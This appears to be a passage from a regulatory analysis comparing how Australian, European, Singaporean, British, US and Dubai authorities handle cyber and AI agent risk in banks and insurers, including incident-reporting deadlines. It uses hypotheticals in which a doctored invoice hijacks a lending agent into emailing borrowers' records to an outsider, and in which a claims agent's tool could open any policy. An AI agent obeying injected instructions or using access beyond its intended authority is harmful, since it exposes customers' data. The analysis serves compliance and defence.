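APRA can act without going to court. In 2023, after reviewing the health insurer Medibank's major cyber incident of October 2022, it raised Medibank's capital requirement by $250 million, as The Market Online reported. Medibank had to hold more capital against losses but kept the money, unlike with a fine. If holding capital costs a company 5% a year, an extra $250 million costs it $12.5 million annually.

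In November 2026, the Federal Court approved an $8 million penalty against Bendigo Bank over a cyber breach at Alliance Bank (Martin, 2026, *Bendigo Bank hit with $8m penalty over Alliance Bank cyber breach*). The attacker had made unauthorised transactions worth about $490,000. The bank reimbursed every affected customer but could not recover about $140,000 of the money.

The court imposed the penalty under the Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR), not for breaching CPS 234 itself. BEAR, a part of the Banking Act, required banks to take reasonable steps to conduct their business with due skill, care and diligence. APRA's *Originating application* (2026) alleged that Bendigo Bank had failed to do so because it lacked adequate login controls, systematic testing and proper governance. APRA's *Bendigo and Adelaide Bank admits to breaching its BEAR obligations* (2026) described the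 missing testing programme as one that CPS 234 required, so the standard helped to show what a careful bank would have done.

Beaton, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *APRA v Bendigo and Adelaide Bank*, call this the first civil penalty case under the accountability regime or its successor, the Financial Accountability Regime. Wood (2026), in *Regulator warns insurers after $8 million Bendigo Bank cyber penalty*, points out that the newer regime applies the same duties to insurers. A similar failure at the insurer could therefore lead to a similar case.

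APRA does not appear to have taken enforcement action over an institution's use of AI. Martin reports that APRA's deputy chair, Therese McCarthy Hockey, linked the Bendigo orders to AI only by saying that frontier models were increasing the risk of cyber attacks. The attack on Bendigo Bank consisted of automated password guessing, which does not require AI.

Beaton and colleagues think that failures in AI governance could lead to cases under the new regime. They are less sure that APRA would sue over poor security alone, because Bendigo Bank had also left a gap in its executives' responsibilities. In August 2022, the bank removed Alliance Bank's technology from its chief transformation officer's duties. A planning document listed the proposed replacement as "TBC", and for a year no executive's formal statement of responsibilities covered that technology.

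The same gap could easily arise with an AI agent. A claims department might buy one from a supplier and run it with little help from the technology division, much as Alliance Bank's managers ran their own software. If a tester then found that an attacker could hijack the agent through invoices, and the report went into a tracking tool that no responsible executive read, APRA would have a case very similar to the one it has already won.

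## How regulators outside Australia treat the same risks

A bank with branches abroad answers to other supervisors as well as APRA. Most of them, like APRA, apply general security rules to AI and add guidance that creates few or no new duties. Their rules on suppliers and incident reports differ much more.

In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed technology risk at financial companies since January 2025. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is both central bank and financial regulator, and the country's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) advises organisations of all kinds. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. In the United States, New York's Department of Financial Services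 (NYDFS) supervises banks and insurers in that state, and three federal agencies share supervision of banks.

| Regime | Prompt injection or agent manipulation | Legal force | Suppliers | First report of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | DORA names neither, but German guidance discusses attacks on models | DORA binds; the German guidance does not | Register of all technology contracts, and compulsory contract terms | 4 hours after classifying it as major, normally within 24 hours of becoming aware |
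| Singapore | MAS guidelines cover all AI; a CSA addendum deals with agents | MAS guidelines are supervisory expectations; CSA's advice is voluntary; the incident rule binds | Institutions are accountable for third-party AI | 1 hour after discovery |
| United Kingdom | The incident and supplier rules name neither | Binding from 18 March 2027 | Notice of new material arrangements, and a yearly register | Expected within 24 hours of deciding that it meets a threshold |
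| New York | Not among the four main risks in 2024 guidance on AI | The cybersecurity regulation binds; the guidance does not | Written policy on suppliers' security | 72 hours after determining that it occurred |
| US federal agencies | The incident rule names neither | The incident rule binds; supplier guidance does not | Suppliers must warn banks of serious disruptions | 36 hours after determining that it occurred |

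### Old rules and new guidance

Guidance from BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, is the closest foreign counterpart to the earlier reading of CPS 234. *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025) applies DORA to AI and classes the model itself as software that an institution must protect. An insurer under DORA would therefore find it hard to argue that its duties cover the harness but not the model. BaFin lists automatic payment of small claims among insurers' uses of AI, and notes that AI in critical functions needs stronger controls than an assistant that people fully supervise.

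BaFin also addresses the case of staff outside the technology department who build complex programs with AI assistants. DORA's requirements on skills and testing apply to these staff too. A claims assessor who built a small tool this way would need to know how to test it, or find someone who does.

BaFin's guidance discusses adversarial attacks on a model in use, and the consultancy ADVISORI reports in *BaFin update on AI & DORA* that it covers prompt injection. BaFin describes the guidance as optional help that sets no supervisory expectations, so ADVISORI overstates its force by writing that BaFin "expects" technical measures against unapproved AI tools.

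Europe's more recent warnings are broader. In their autumn 2026 risk update, the EU's three supervisory authorities named external dependencies and emerging technologies as key vulnerabilities (EBA, *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit*, 2026). In December, authorities faced calls to develop "quick and dirty" answers to AI cyber threats and to act on poor patching by large technology companies (Clancy, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, 2026).

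Singapore has gone further than APRA in writing guidance specifically for AI. The guidelines MAS issued on 7 October 2026 apply to every financial institution and every type of AI. Institutions should meet the first group of expectations from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). MAS expects boards to oversee AI risks, with clear accountability. It also expects institutions to manage those risks throughout a system's life, in proportion to their seriousness, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

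Singapore is also still developing its guidance on agents. CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reported in July that agents might face more safety checks before carrying out a task, and MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance institutions need. In October 2025, CSA put its addendum on securing agents out for consultation. For now, a bank in Singapore that installs an agent has voluntary security advice and expectations that have not yet taken effect.

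MAS has also addressed the use of customers' own agents. In November 2026 its chief, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers not to give agents their login details (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank check an agent's identity and authority. If the protocol works, a bank could accept a customer's agent under the agent's own identity instead of blocking it or recording its actions as the customer's.

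British regulators have concentrated on attackers' use of AI. In a joint statement in May 2026, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told firms to prepare for faster and more disruptive attacks under their existing operational resilience rules. On 2 September the FCA published observations from firms, which introduced no rules, guidance or expectations (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The observations cover harness engineering. Some firms told the FCA that small trials had shown where checks on newly found flaws stalled and whether their change processes could handle more findings.

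The FCA and three other British regulators have also published a paper on agents through their joint forum, the DRCF, but only to inform debate.

The American texts are older. The federal agencies adopted their incident rule in 2021, before the term "prompt injection" was coined. In October 2024, NYDFS issued guidance on four AI risks: social engineering, stronger cyber attacks, theft of private information and dependence on suppliers. The guidance imposed no new requirements, but New York institutions still had to assess their risks and protect their systems under the state's cybersecurity regulation, whose general wording covers AI agents much as CPS 234's does.

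### Which suppliers the rules reach

Salesloft's Drift chatbot is a good test of supplier rules because it was a minor product that held tokens with broad access. DORA requires a register of all contracts for technology services, so a European bank that used Drift would have had to list it. In Britain, the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) will require banks and many larger firms to notify the regulator of new or significantly changed "material" arrangements and submit a register of material arrangements each year. A bank might well leave a website chatbot off that register. A British bank that judges materiality by price or by the effect of an outage will miss connectors like Drift, so it should also check what each supplier's tokens give access to.

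DORA also prescribes contract terms. Contracts for services that support critical or important functions must meet stricter terms, including rights to inspect and audit the supplier. EU authorities can designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. Direct oversight helps small institutions most, because they have the least bargaining power with large suppliers.

The US federal rule requires suppliers themselves to notify their bank customers as soon as possible after an incident that has materially disrupted, or is likely to materially disrupt, a covered service for four hours or more. The theft of Drift's tokens would probably not have met that test, because the thieves copied data while the service kept running. A US bank therefore needs a contract clause that requires notice of stolen credentials even if no service is disrupted.

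Financial institutions in Singapore remain accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The same principle applies elsewhere, but the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has stated it specifically for AI, which makes it harder for a bank to blame the developer of a hijacked model.

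### One incident, six deadlines

Suppose an Australian bank has a subsidiary in Frankfurt and branches in London, Singapore and New York, which all use the same agent to read documents from business borrowers. In May 2027 a doctored invoice makes the agent email borrowers' records to an outsider. The bank shuts the agent down, which halts business lending in every office.

Staff confirm the leak at 8:00 on a Tuesday, London time. At 10:00 they decide that the incident is serious enough to report everywhere. If the present rules still apply and the British ones start as planned, the latest times for the first reports, all in London time, are:

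1. **Singapore, Tuesday 9:00.** MAS's technology risk notice allows one hour from discovery.
2. **Frankfurt, Tuesday 14:00.** The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) allows four hours from classification as a major incident.
3. **London, Wednesday 10:00.** The PRA's *SS1/26* (2026) sets an expectation of 24 hours from the decision that an incident meets a threshold.
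4. **US federal agency, Wednesday 22:00.** The limit is 36 hours from the bank's determination.
5. **APRA, Friday 8:00.** The limit is 72 hours from awareness.
6. **NYDFS, Friday 10:00.** The limit is 72 hours from the bank's determination.

The bank's head office in Sydney discovers the leak in the late afternoon. Singapore's notification deadline passes an hour before the bank has finished deciding how serious the incident is, so someone in Singapore must be able to send a short notice without waiting for head office.

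When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. The FCA's 24 hours also run from the firm's determination, not from detection, according to the law firm TLT. A bank that takes two days to assess an incident could still meet the FCA's deadline, though its supervisor might ask why the assessment took so long. The European rule limits that delay by also requiring a report within 24 hours of the bank becoming aware of the incident. If the bank first judges an incident minor and reclassifies it later, it has four hours from the reclassification to report. Agreeing on a written test for seriousness in advance would save time under both rules.

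The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the FCA will still expect payment service providers to report an incident within four hours of detecting it. If the agent had handled payments, the London branch would need to check whether that shorter limit applied. In the EU, some financial companies may postpone a report due at a weekend until noon on the next working day, but banks may not do so for their first or second report.

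Firms need more evidence for the later reports. The European Commission requires a second report within 72 hours of the first, even if nothing has changed, and a final report, including the root cause and costs, within a month of the last update. The PRA allows 30 working days after the incident is resolved for the final report, or up to 60 if the firm cannot finish sooner. It expects the firm to take reasonable steps to get the cause from a supplier. If only the supplier keeps the full context that the model received, the contract has to guarantee the firm access to it in time for the report.

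### How a foreign report reaches APRA

Paragraph 35(b) of CPS 234 requires a bank to tell APRA about any information security incident it has notified to another regulator, whether or not the incident is material to the Australian bank as a whole. The Singapore branch's notice on Tuesday morning triggers this duty, and the bank should send APRA the same facts that day rather than wait until Friday.

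The start of the 72 hours is less clear if the bank notifies the foreign regulator well after discovering the incident. Suppose the bank finds a small leak, sees no need to tell APRA, and reports it in Frankfurt a week later after reclassifying it as major. If the 72 hours ran from the discovery of the leak, APRA's deadline would fall before the foreign notice that created the duty to notify APRA. The more sensible reading is that the 72 hours start when the bank knows that it has an incident reported to another regulator. A cautious bank would avoid the uncertainty by notifying both regulators on the same day.

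Paragraph 35(b) means that the lowest reporting threshold abroad can also become the threshold in Australia. New York's rule similarly requires a bank to notify NYDFS of any incident that affects it and must be reported to another government body. A leak of a few New Yorkers' records could therefore be reported to the state's attorney general under its data breach law, then to NYDFS, and then to APRA. The bank's staff in Sydney need to hear about every foreign notice, including those that lawyers abroad consider routine.

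A blocked attack may be reportable in one country and not in another. If the harness stops the email to the outsider, the British rules do not require an incident report, because the PRA excludes near misses that cause no disruption or data loss. Firms must still notify the PRA of anything it would reasonably expect to know about. The US federal rule requires a report only when there is actual harm. In the EU, an institution may voluntarily report a significant cyber threat and describe how it prevented the damage. Under CPS 234, it is unclear whether a blocked attack is a potential compromise.

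If the hijacking itself counts as an information security incident, voluntarily reporting it in Frankfurt could trigger a second notice under paragraph 35(b). The bank should decide how to classify a blocked attack before reporting it, but it would be a pity if fear of a second notice kept it from sharing a useful warning.

### International work and the Dubai paper

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the world's major economies, makes recommendations that do not bind institutions. In June 2026 it called for tighter controls on agents in finance and warned that their risks could "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that frontier AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate threat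 to financial stability. He was also concerned about reliance on a few AI and cloud companies, according to Insurance Business' *APRA's chair just linked AI to cyber risk* (2026). The FSB's attention moved from institutions' own agents towards attackers and shared suppliers, as APRA's did in its statements that year.

The Dubai Financial Services Authority, which regulates the emirate's international financial centre, gives more attention to agents in *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper written with a Cambridge research initiative. The paper examines four dimensions of resilience: speed (whether an institution can close a weakness before someone uses it), reach (which dependencies lie behind its direct suppliers), authority (what its agents may do) and trust (whether it can rely on its systems and records after an attack). It is based on regulatory material up to 23 October and is not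 policy, guidance or a signal of future requirements.

The chapter on authority divides controls into five connected areas and reviews reported agent activity. It starts from the difference between an agent's capability, its access and the authority its owner intended. The insurer meant its claims agent to read only the claimant's policy, but the agent's original lookup tool could open any policy. The DFSA's collaborators argue that institutions should control intended outcomes as well as permitted actions, as the insurer did when it limited what the tool could open.

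On reach, they warn that using several suppliers can hide reliance on the same model, infrastructure or identity service. For example, an insurer could buy its claims agent and its fraud checker from different companies when both run on the same model. They also point out that defensive steps that protect one institution can spread disruption when many institutions take them at once. If 50 insurers cut off a shared connector on the same morning, each protects its records, but customers across the industry may have to wait for their claims.

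The fourth dimension covers cleanup after an agent is stopped, which reporting rules mostly leave out. An institution that stops an agent halfway through its work has to complete the unfinished tasks and reconcile the results before it can trust its records. For the claims agent, that could mean finding every claim where the payment went out but the customer's letter did not, and checking which of those payments were based on a doctored invoice.
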